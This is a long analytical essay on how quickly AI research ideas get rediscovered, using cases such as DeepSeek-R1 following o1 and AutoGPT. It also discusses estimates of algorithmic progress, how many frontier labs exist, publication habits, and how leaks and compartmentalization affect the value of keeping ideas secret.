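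The cancellation fails when automation speeds up some kinds of search more than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help more where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. Suppose labs search for ordinary ideas at 40 times human speed but for architectures at only four times. If a new architecture is otherwise no harder to find, labs will find 300 ordinary ideas before they rediscover it. Disclosing it therefore brings it forward by much more progress than it would have when humans did all the searching. This may be the most important exception, since the largest known gain came from an architecture.

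The assumption of a constant M is also doubtful. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect diminishing returns because researchers pick the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. In the extreme case where no new ideas open up, the disclosed idea is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so on average 15 of the 30 others come before it. If all ideas get harder at the same rate, the lag grows by the same factor as progress slows. In both cases, the result still doesn't depend on the number or speed of searchers.

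Search speed does matter if new ideas become findable on a schedule that search can't influence. Suppose larger computers make 12 new ideas findable each year. However fast labs search, they can then make no more than 12 ideas' worth of progress a year in the long run, because fast labs use up the findable ideas and have to wait for more. Doubling their speed halves the lag, and so also halves the progress made during it.

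Some evidence supports this kind of limit. An idea whose gain grows with scale can look modest in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of computing power would hold back the discovery of such ideas as well as their use. Labs can probably find many small improvements with the computers they have, but may need bigger computers to find some of the largest.

The third assumption is that labs search independently. If they follow the same hunches or run similar AI systems, the formula should use a number smaller than the actual number of labs. The lag then changes as it would if some labs had dropped out.

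### From the size of an idea to days

The same 10% improvement is worth more time in a slow field than in a fast one. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, an idea that makes training x times as efficient is worth

365 × ln(x) / ln(r) days

of ordinary progress. A 10% gain (x = 1.1) is worth about 32 days if efficiency triples every year and 19 days if it grows sixfold.

Disclosing the idea lets the field reach each level of efficiency 32 days earlier than it otherwise would have. This lead lasts until the idea would have been discovered a second time, when a field without the disclosure would gain the same 10% and catch up. If that lag is three months, AI is 32 days ahead for three months.

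For a large idea, the lag before a rival would find it limits how much disclosure can speed up progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computing power in its main training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of difficult science questions. The estimates for other tests and models centred on roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty and little or no gain on some tasks. A tenfold gain is worth 2.1 years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. But if a rival would have found the same method three months later, disclosure brings no level of performance forward by more than three months.

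The number of searchers therefore affects large and small ideas differently. If five labs replace 200 human groups and search at the same speed, the lag grows from three months to ten years. The time saved by a tenfold idea rises from three months to 2.1 years. A 10% idea still puts the field 32 days ahead, but the lead lasts ten years instead of three months.

A lab can usually apply a training idea only when it starts a new training run, which makes the gain uneven. Eth and Davidson note that training each new generation of AI systems could take months. Suppose that a lab starts a run every four months, and that the lag between discovery and rediscovery is three months. There is a 75% chance that a run starts during the lag, in which case the lab applies the idea four months earlier. Otherwise it gains nothing, so the average gain is still three months.

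### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to argue that ideas are worth protecting, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this estimate, giving it as 8.4 months with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and combines it with others, including one of nine months for image recognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

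Newer estimates differ much more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's essay lists three statistical studies from 2025 with central estimates of threefold, sixfold and sixteenfold. The 95% interval for the sixfold estimate runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, including improvements made after a model's main training, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold.

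The lowest and highest estimates are even further apart. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least computing power that has been enough to reach each level of capability. By this measure, the requirement halves every two months.

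| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Value of a 10% gain | Value of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 74 days | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 47 days | 3.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | 3× | 32 days | 2.1 years |
| Middle of the three 2025 studies listed by Epoch AI | 6× | 19 days | 1.3 years |
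| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 15 days | 1 year |
| MIRI, reaching a fixed level of capability | 60× | 8.5 days | 7 months |

Weak data explain part of the disagreement. Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, and a trend line may be based on a handful of models. In Ho's example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4, a rival model released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

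The estimates also measure different things. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation, and reach an existing level of capability with little compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of that model's training compute. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because someone has to train the larger model first. The sixtyfold rate is therefore a poor guide to how long a frontier lab would need to make up for a missing idea. The 1.6-fold rate is probably too low, because it leaves out better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the gains. A rate between threefold and tenfold seems reasonable for a frontier lab, which would then need two to five weeks to make up a 10% gain.

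That range counts only progress in algorithms and data. Frontier developers have also increased the computing power of their largest training runs about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that is a fifteenfold increase a year, and at that rate a 10% idea equals only 13 days of progress.

On the other hand, if a few ideas produced most past gains, the threefold rate may overstate how fast new ideas arrive. Much of the measured growth could have come from using the transformer at ever larger scales. The improvements that did not depend on scale add up to a factor of only 2.6 in 11 years, and at that pace a 10% idea would be worth about 13 months. Gundlach and colleagues left better data and better ways of splitting text into units out of that total because they considered the gains too uncertain. If the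 rough values they quote for both are included, the same idea would be worth about five months. A small idea can therefore be worth two weeks of a frontier lab's total progress, but several months of the progress that comes from new small ideas alone.

An improvement can also yield a smaller gain alongside others than it does alone. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a factor of 7.9, which is a third less on a logarithmic scale. If a 10% idea lost the same share of its gain, it would be worth 21 days at the threefold rate instead of 32.

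### What remains after the rediscovery

The first discovery can leave the field ahead even after a second one. If the idea helped researchers work faster during the lag, they made other discoveries sooner than they otherwise would have. Working 5% faster over a three-month lag, or 91 days, leaves the field about 4.6 days ahead.

The 5% is illustrative, but figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar value. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In the estimates they use, a 10% gain in training efficiency raises the score by about 0.6 points if the developer uses the saved compute to train a more capable model. They also calculate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that each point has recently raised research productivity by around 9%. Multiplying the two gives 5.6%, if the pace of progress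 rises in proportion to productivity.

This figure is optimistic for a single idea because the productivity reports come from the engineers and companies themselves. The lab also has to train the better model and give it to its researchers before their work speeds up. If that takes 60 of the 91 days, only a day and a half of the lead remains.

Measured in progress, this lasting gain follows the same rule as the lag. A 5% faster pace during a lag in which the field would have found 30 ideas adds 1.5 ideas. Two hundred human groups take three months to find 30 ideas and five labs at human speed take ten years, but both end up 1.5 ideas ahead. In time, that lead is 4.6 days for the 200 groups and six months for the five labs.

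Whether the lead lasts depends on what drives progress. If progress depended only on the current state of the algorithms, a field that was 4.6 days ahead would stay 4.6 days ahead, and those days would contain more progress as the field sped up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate without additional staff or computing power if each point on the capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The recent figure is 9%, although they see signs that it is rising. As long as progress depends on new chips and staff, which arrive on the same dates with or without the disclosure, the lead shrinks over time.

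## How long have AI ideas taken to appear a second time?

AI research is easy to date because researchers post papers online as soon as they finish them and companies announce new models on a known day. The table groups some ideas that appeared twice according to what the second team could have known about the first result. A case counts as independent if the second team had done most of its work before the first result became public, and as replication after demonstration if the team set out to match a result it had already seen.

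| Idea | First appearance | Second appearance | Gap | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 | 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Independent |
| Smooth substitute for discrete choices | 2 November 2016 | 3 November 2016 | 1 day | Independent |
| Image translation without matched pairs | 15 March 2017 | 30 March and 8 April 2017 | 15 and 24 days | Independent |
| Protein structure prediction in the style of AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | Mid-2021 | About 7 months | Replication |
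| Language model run in a loop as an agent | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 2 weeks | Unclear |
| Large-scale training of models to reason | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months | Unclear for DeepSeek, probably replication for Moonshot AI |

### Papers posted days apart

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and learns to generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted the method in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted essentially the same method four weeks later, in January 2014. That is very little time to read a paper, work out the mathematics and run the experiments, so the second team had almost certainly started before the first paper came out.

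The 2016 case concerns networks that have to choose between separate options. Training makes small adjustments to a network, and a hard choice doesn't respond to them. Two teams found the same smooth approximation to such a choice and posted it on consecutive days. Eric Jang's team credits Chris Maddison's with discovering it independently. But members of both teams worked for Google or its sister company DeepMind, so the teams may have been less separate than rival labs would be.

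In 2017, teams in South Korea, California and Canada each posted a method for turning one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras, without training on matched pairs. The Californian group had published a method that needed matched pairs a few months earlier, and removing that requirement was a natural next step.

Some AI ideas have therefore had a rediscovery lag of weeks. We don't know how many, because people remember these cases for their close dates. Conference deadlines also bunch papers together, so two teams that had the idea months apart may still post in the same week. A university group could test any of the three ideas on a few graphics chips, and many groups were looking, so these cases are closer to the earlier model's 200 human groups than to its five labs.

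### Seven months to approach AlphaFold 2

In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 far outperformed every other entry in CASP14, a blind contest in predicting protein shapes. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team got fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

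The academics already knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from the aligned sequences of related proteins to a three-dimensional structure, that it used attention, and that part of the network handled rotations of the molecule consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, the measures of error that DeepMind had trained it to reduce, or its other training innovations. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

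One capable group therefore took seven months to turn an outline into a working system, which was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The contest gives better evidence about rediscovery because all the groups had to submit predictions before seeing anyone else's results. No other group came near AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Without the demonstration, the second system would probably have taken longer than seven months, though nobody can say how much longer.

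### Reasoning models, from February 2024 to January 2025

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek had part of this method seven months before OpenAI announced the first such model.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, that February. For each question the model writes a group of answers. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

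A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict rewards. GRPO does without it and needs much less memory and computing power.

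DeepSeek tried GRPO on a small model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but not an obvious breakthrough. At least eight of the GRPO paper's eleven authors later became core contributors to DeepSeek's first full reasoning model.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. It also reports that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Rivals therefore learned which kind of training worked, which two quantities to increase and what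 score to aim for.

Outsiders did not learn how OpenAI built o1. OpenAI published a few worked examples but hid the raw chains of thought from users, and it listed competitive advantage among its reasons. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning test for AI systems, recalled in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) that outsiders could only speculate about o1. The foundation had guessed that OpenAI used human experts and automated systems to label the individual steps of the reasoning.

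DeepSeek found that it did not need such labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes applying GRPO to a model with 671 billion parameters and rewarding only a correct final answer and a simple format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work, although nobody had trained it on examples of checking. The team had also tried scoring each reasoning step and searching through a tree of partial solutions, neither of which OpenAI's announcement had ruled out, but had given up on both.

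Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month. It used a different learning algorithm from DeepSeek's model, but both relied on long chains of thought and did not use tree search. Both companies had seen o1 four months earlier, and its announcement probably set the timing for both models, although on their own they look like a multiple discovery with a lag of days. DeepSeek had released a preview of its model in November, ten weeks after o1.

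### Did DeepSeek need o1?

GRPO is good evidence that DeepSeek was already heading in this direction, and another experiment might show that it had gone further. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developer had tuned in the ordinary way. They place this work "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model", which may refer to the experiment or only to the base model. The reason they give is that the base model should not have seen any text from reasoning models, and that only requires the base model to have come out before o1.

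DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI because the web pages used to train its large base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add this text on purpose, but accepts that the base model may have picked up knowledge from it. This would have made the base model better at reasoning, but the researchers would not have learned from it how to train the model.

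o1 probably sped up a project that DeepSeek had already begun. The company had the algorithm and the people by February 2024, and it released its 671-billion-parameter model that December. Without o1, it might have needed some months longer, but a delay of many years is hard to believe. The evidence that Moonshot AI had already begun a similar project is weaker, because it has no comparable paper from before September 2024.

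Announcement dates also don't show the full lag. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the first discovery probably predates September 2024. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, a company's product release dates are a poor guide to when its researchers got an idea working.

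### The four minute mile

Epoch AI uses the phrase "four minute mile" for cases where one lab's breakthrough leads others to put much more effort into the same idea, which is the AI version of Wiener's point about the atomic bomb. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one the next month. Even in running, it is uncertain whether Bannister's success led to Landy's, because Landy had come within about two seconds of four minutes well before Bannister's race.

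A simple calculation shows how far this effect can shorten a lag. Let T be the time a rival takes to match a demonstrated result, and F the part of it that extra effort can't shorten, such as the final training run. If the demonstration makes the rival search c times as hard for this idea, its lag without the demonstration would have been about

L = c × (T − F) + F

If a lab was dividing its effort equally among 30 ideas and now puts half its total effort into one of them, c is 15. If T is four months and F is zero, L is five years. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run might take three months. If F is three months, only the remaining month of searching is multiplied by 15, and L falls to 18 months. If the lab was already putting half its effort into the idea, c is 1 and L is four months.

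The four months between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore consistent with a rediscovery lag of anywhere from four months to five years, depending on what a lab was doing before. DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics since at least February, so its c was probably well below 15. A lab that had done little of this work would have a higher c, and its quick success after September would be weaker evidence of when it would have found the method alone.

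### Why did it take until 2024?

The reasoning-model case is also evidence that rediscovery can be slow. The idea of using reinforcement learning on chains of thought was public long before o1. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick, which a paper introduced in May 2022. Developers were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. Some people who followed the field recall many discussions of combining the two in 2022 and 2023.

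The labs were also interested in the idea. *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a "holy grail" for many leading labs. Yet 28 months passed between the step-by-step paper and the first demonstration that the combination worked at scale, by OpenAI. DeepSeek showed the same four months later.

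One explanation is that earlier models were too weak. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes produces. With GRPO, if all 16 sampled answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a one in a thousand chance of answering correctly gets at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. At 15.6%, the AIME score from which DeepSeek's large model started, it gets at least one in 93% of groups. A method that seems useless can therefore work well after a moderate improvement in the base model.

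DeepSeek's own trials support this. Guo and colleagues report that models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters "consistently failed" to improve much on the AIME and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve.

But size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2-Math-7B improved a lot with only 7 billion parameters, probably because its developer had already trained it heavily on mathematics. Also, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and DeepSeek released a model of about 230 billion parameters in May 2024, four months before o1. If a strong base model had been the only obstacle, someone could have shown the result sooner.

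Small trials were also easy to misread. A lab that ran one in 2023 might have seen a gain of a few points, or none, and dropped the idea. When a new method fails, researchers often can't tell whether the idea is wrong or their code has a mistake, and they have little theory to help them decide.

The standard tools made failure more likely. Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, and PPO did considerably worse when one setting was left at the default used in most public versions of the software. Changing that setting from 0.95 to 1 removed most of the difference. They also suspect that the way PPO usually keeps a model close to its starting point penalises long answers, and so may stop the chains of thought from growing. A team with the right idea could have used the usual algorithm and settings and concluded that the idea did not work.

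DeepSeek's model improved sharply after training step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of its answers to about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A lab that kept answers short or stopped training early would have missed that gain.

The labs may also have been busy with other things, such as building larger models and turning chatbots into products. There is less evidence for this than for the technical obstacles, and the labs' interest in the combination counts against it. But technical obstacles also affect priorities, because a manager is more likely to fund a large trial of an idea when small trials look promising, and here they often didn't.

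Most likely, better base models made the method possible, while unhelpful defaults and weak early results delayed the large trial that would have revealed it. The rediscovery of Mendel's work suggests a similar pattern, in which the chance of finding an idea stays low for years and then rises quickly.

An idea can therefore have one lag for the concept and a much longer one for a working version. Many people had the concept by 2022, so publishing it again would have changed almost nothing. Proof that it worked was scarce until September 2024, when OpenAI's announcement probably moved several labs forward by months. Detailed recipes became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each described theirs. As with the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture, removing either paper alone would have set the field back less than removing both. DeepSeek also reported its failed attempts, which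 could save other teams from repeating them.

### Catching up without rediscovering

One way to measure the lag is to compare the best closed models with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Open models come mostly from companies with less computing power than the frontier labs. Epoch AI, using its index of benchmark results, describes their distance behind the frontier in April 2026 as a "constant-ish lag". For reasoning, the lag was about four months on the AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's R1, released openly in January 2025, matched the score that OpenAI had announced for o1 in September 2024.

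This gap measures how long it takes to catch up by any means. A company can find the missing idea itself, but it can also read about it, hire someone who knows it, or train on a rival's outputs. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on answers from its Claude models.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can work better than knowing how the stronger model was trained. Guo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. It solved 47% of the AIME problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when they instead trained it on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. Distillation therefore tends to make the time open models take to catch up shorter than the time labs take to rediscover an idea.

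Other factors make the gap longer. A company that knows every idea the frontier labs use may still trail them because it can't afford equally large training runs. Even a company that learned how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release would need months to train its own. Because some factors lengthen the gap and others shorten it, it doesn't give even a rough upper or lower limit on the time to rediscovery.

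### Did safety researchers speed AI up?

AI safety researchers have argued for years about how much their own work has sped up AI progress. Some have asked colleagues to stop any work directly aimed at making AI systems more capable. Others reply that the ideas were about to appear anyway, so any one publication sped up progress by only weeks.

AutoGPT is one example of an AI idea appearing a second time. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group ARC Evals, now METR, tested whether the model could act on its own. They ran it in a loop in which it could execute code and plan further steps. OpenAI described the test in a public document about the model's risks. About two weeks later, a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal the user set.

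Some safety researchers suspect that the document inspired the program. But many programmers were already building similar things with LangChain, a software library for linking calls to language models, and one estimate is that the document made at most a few weeks' difference. That is a guess, but it is based on how many other people were close, which is the right kind of evidence. The loop needed no large training run, so anyone with access to the model could have tried it.

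The reply is that safety researchers sped AI up mainly through things other than papers. People concerned about safety helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for a large part of recent progress. On this view, safety researchers did a small share of all AI research but a much larger share of the work by people who took very advanced AI seriously early on. They also described in detail what such systems might look like, which gave others a plan to follow.

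In the earlier model, a paper moves one idea forward by its rediscovery lag, while a new lab raises the rate at which the field finds every idea. If four equal labs share their findings and a fifth joins them, the field moves 25% faster, and after four years it has gained an extra year of progress at the old pace. That is a much larger gain than getting one idea three weeks early.

The 25% figure is too high for a real lab, because its founders, staff and investors would otherwise have put some of their time and money into existing labs, and someone else might have founded a similar company a little later. But even a fifth of that effect would add up to more than two months over four years. So the estimate of a few weeks for AutoGPT may well be right and still leave out most of what safety researchers contributed.

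Some people who accept that safety researchers had a large effect in the past expect new recruits to have a smaller one. Ten years ago, few people were trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities, so one more serious researcher or company could make a noticeable difference. Now the frontier labs pursue that goal openly, and someone who joins them is more likely to do work that a colleague would soon have done anyway.

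## How many independent groups search the AI frontier today?

In December 2026, five companies can probably test a new training idea at the largest scale: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Including Microsoft and Amazon, which also own huge data centres and train their own models, would bring the count to seven. A stricter count might include only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have most often had the strongest models.

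The earlier examples' assumption of five labs is therefore close to the real number, but only for ideas that need a very large training run. Many more groups can test ideas that need less compute. Some of them also publish what they find, so everyone else learns it sooner.

### Computing power and search

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic.

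Most of an AI lab's computing power goes into experiments, so a lab with a larger budget can usually try more ideas. If the discovery rate rose in proportion to the budget, matching Anthropic's search speed would take more than 20 companies of this size. The rate probably rises more slowly, because a lab tries its most promising ideas first. If the rate rose with the square root of the budget, a company with a twentieth of Anthropic's budget would search at 22% of Anthropic's speed, and five such companies would be enough to match it.

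MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. Epoch AI concludes that they still have to pay for research even though they copy other labs. This is a reason to count them as searchers, although some of their experiments are probably attempts to reproduce what frontier labs have already done.

DeepSeek has much less money than OpenAI, but it has spent far more on hardware than a university group could afford. It can look much smaller than it is because it reported spending only $5.6 million on computing power to train its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure covers the final training run and leaves out the research before it. They cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

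The number of frontier labs could change with the supply of chips. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap in chip supply is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own advanced chips. If the gap closed, several Chinese companies could join the five frontier labs.

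### Ideas that need a large run

Some ideas, like the transformer, save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs. A small group can test such an idea and fail to see its value. Suppose an idea makes no difference in a small run, but training with it becomes 12% more efficient with every tenfold increase in scale. In a run three times as large, the gain is less than 6%, which a researcher could easily attribute to chance. In a run 100,000 times as large, the idea cuts the computing power needed by 43%. The small group may drop the idea, or publish a modest result that nobody follows up.

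Epoch AI observes that many of the most notable innovations, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power. That fits the argument about scale, but people also tend to credit an idea to whoever first shows it works in a large model. For example, many people had thought of training models to reason before OpenAI had a working version. And the Google researchers who invented the transformer trained their first models on a single machine with eight graphics chips, which many universities could have afforded.

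Rich labs can also hire better researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for differences in prices. Some of the apparent advantage of computing power may therefore come from having better researchers.

DeepSeek has still produced important ideas. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the information about earlier text that a model keeps in memory while generating more. Its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, also saves memory and computing power. A developer can measure such savings without a record-breaking training run. The two ideas are therefore good evidence that a lab with less computing power can find ways to improve efficiency, but weak evidence that it can find ideas that only work at the largest scale.

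Epoch AI suggests that labs with little computing power have more reason to try risky methods that could save a lot of it, while frontier labs may keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them much more. If so, one more lab that is short of chips, like DeepSeek, might add more to the search for unusual ideas than you would expect from its budget.

### What can outsiders test?

The number of searchers depends on how much it costs to test an idea. The table gives rough counts. Its middle row adds nine developers to the five frontier labs: seven in China (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance), Mistral AI in France, and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States.

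| What it takes to see that the idea works | Who can test it | Approximate number of searchers |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest training runs | Frontier labs | 5 |
| A large but not record-breaking run | Frontier labs, Chinese companies and other developers of open models | 15 |
| A finished model and a few chips | All of these, plus universities, start-ups and hobbyists | Hundreds or more |

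The last row covers many of the ideas that improve a model after its main training or make a finished model more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such methods can be cheap and simple enough for a small team, or even one person, to get much more out of a public model. AutoGPT was one such idea.

Open models also let outsiders run automated researchers. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one and have it write code and plan experiments without a frontier lab's permission. But their hardware still limits how many experiments they can run. A group with eight chips has about 70,000 chip-hours a year. If testing an idea takes 1,000 chip-hours, the group can test 70 ideas a year, however many its automated researchers propose. If a test takes one chip-hour, the group can run 70,000 a year, far more than people could set up by hand, so automation would help enormously. Outsiders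 with automated researchers should therefore be strongest in the kinds of search that need little compute, where outsiders were already most numerous.

But they may not have access to the best automated researchers. Epoch AI points out that frontier labs could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. It also expects that in the next few years these labs will be able to speed up their own research by running more of the best models than their competitors can.

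The future supply of open models is uncertain too. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, but Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, seemed to be moving away from them in early 2026, although it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually.

### How much do frontier labs publish?

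Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading labs had stopped publishing their algorithmic advances. He said everything had been published until a couple of years earlier, including the basic recipe of training ever larger transformers on internet text and many of the details that made it efficient. He also thought that almost all frontier progress was now happening inside the labs, and that academia had become "surprisingly irrelevant".

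Aschenbrenner had worked at a frontier lab, but he was also arguing that labs should guard their secrets better, and he gave no count of papers. OpenAI's announcement of o1 a few months later fits his description, since the company published the model's scores but not the method behind them.

Frontier labs have more reason to share safety work than methods that make training cheaper, since publishing those methods gives away an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a strategy in which other companies adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Developers of open models have been more forthcoming about their training methods. DeepSeek, for example, published both GRPO and the recipe for R1.

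A small developer that publishes can matter more than its share of the search suggests. Suppose five frontier labs lack an idea, each would take five years on average to find it alone, and none would tell the others. On average, one of them finds it after a year, but any given lab still waits five years. Now add a developer that searches at a quarter of the speed of each lab and publishes everything. The average time to the first discovery falls only from 12 months to 11.4, but each lab's average wait falls from five years to four. With four such developers, each lab's average wait falls to two and a half years.

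### Leaks and compartments

A lab's ideas can leak even if it doesn't publish them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain an idea without permission, including stealing code, watching a researcher's screen in a public place, recruiting former employees and getting staff to reveal information in conversation. A lab's own coding assistant could also reveal an idea if it can read the whole codebase and answers a question from someone who isn't supposed to know about the idea.

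The 20 experts consulted worried most about people as a source of leaks. They also judged some routes to a leak feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how often such leaks happen.

A leak gives rivals the idea sooner, but it doesn't add another group that could have found it on its own. If the first lab had never had the idea, there would have been nothing to leak. Leaks can also reduce the number of independent searchers, because labs that hear about each other's unpublished results may start to pursue the same ideas.

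Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as the main defence, dividing a lab into compartments so that fewer people know a whole idea and fewer computers store it. Aschenbrenner thought this could work. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but probably only dozens at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that rivals would take two years on average to find an idea themselves, and that everyone who knows it has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting it slip to them. The rates of discovery and leakage add up:

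| People who know the idea | Leaks per year | Discoveries by rivals per year | Average time until a rival has the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 months |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 22 months |

The rediscovery lag is two years in both rows. If the lab published the idea at once, its rivals would gain eight months in the first row and 22 months in the second. Disclosure therefore makes a bigger difference when labs keep secrets well.

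The calculation treats an idea as either known or unknown to a person, but Aschenbrenner accepted that more people would need to know the general concept than the details. Compartmentalization would then protect the details better than the concept, and a rival that learned only the concept would still have to make it work.

Compartments also slow research. The first two of the RAND study's five levels of protection resemble ordinary good practice and cost little. The top two require isolated, shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would probably change how a lab works, and some may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner argued that American labs would do better to work at 90% speed and keep their secrets than to work at full speed and lose them. If every lab slowed by 10%, the average rediscovery lag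 would grow by 11%. In the example above, restricting who knows the idea has a much larger effect.

### Do secrets or chips decide who leads?

Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, which he thought could help as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed algorithms would become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build up, and a hundredfold advantage takes about four.

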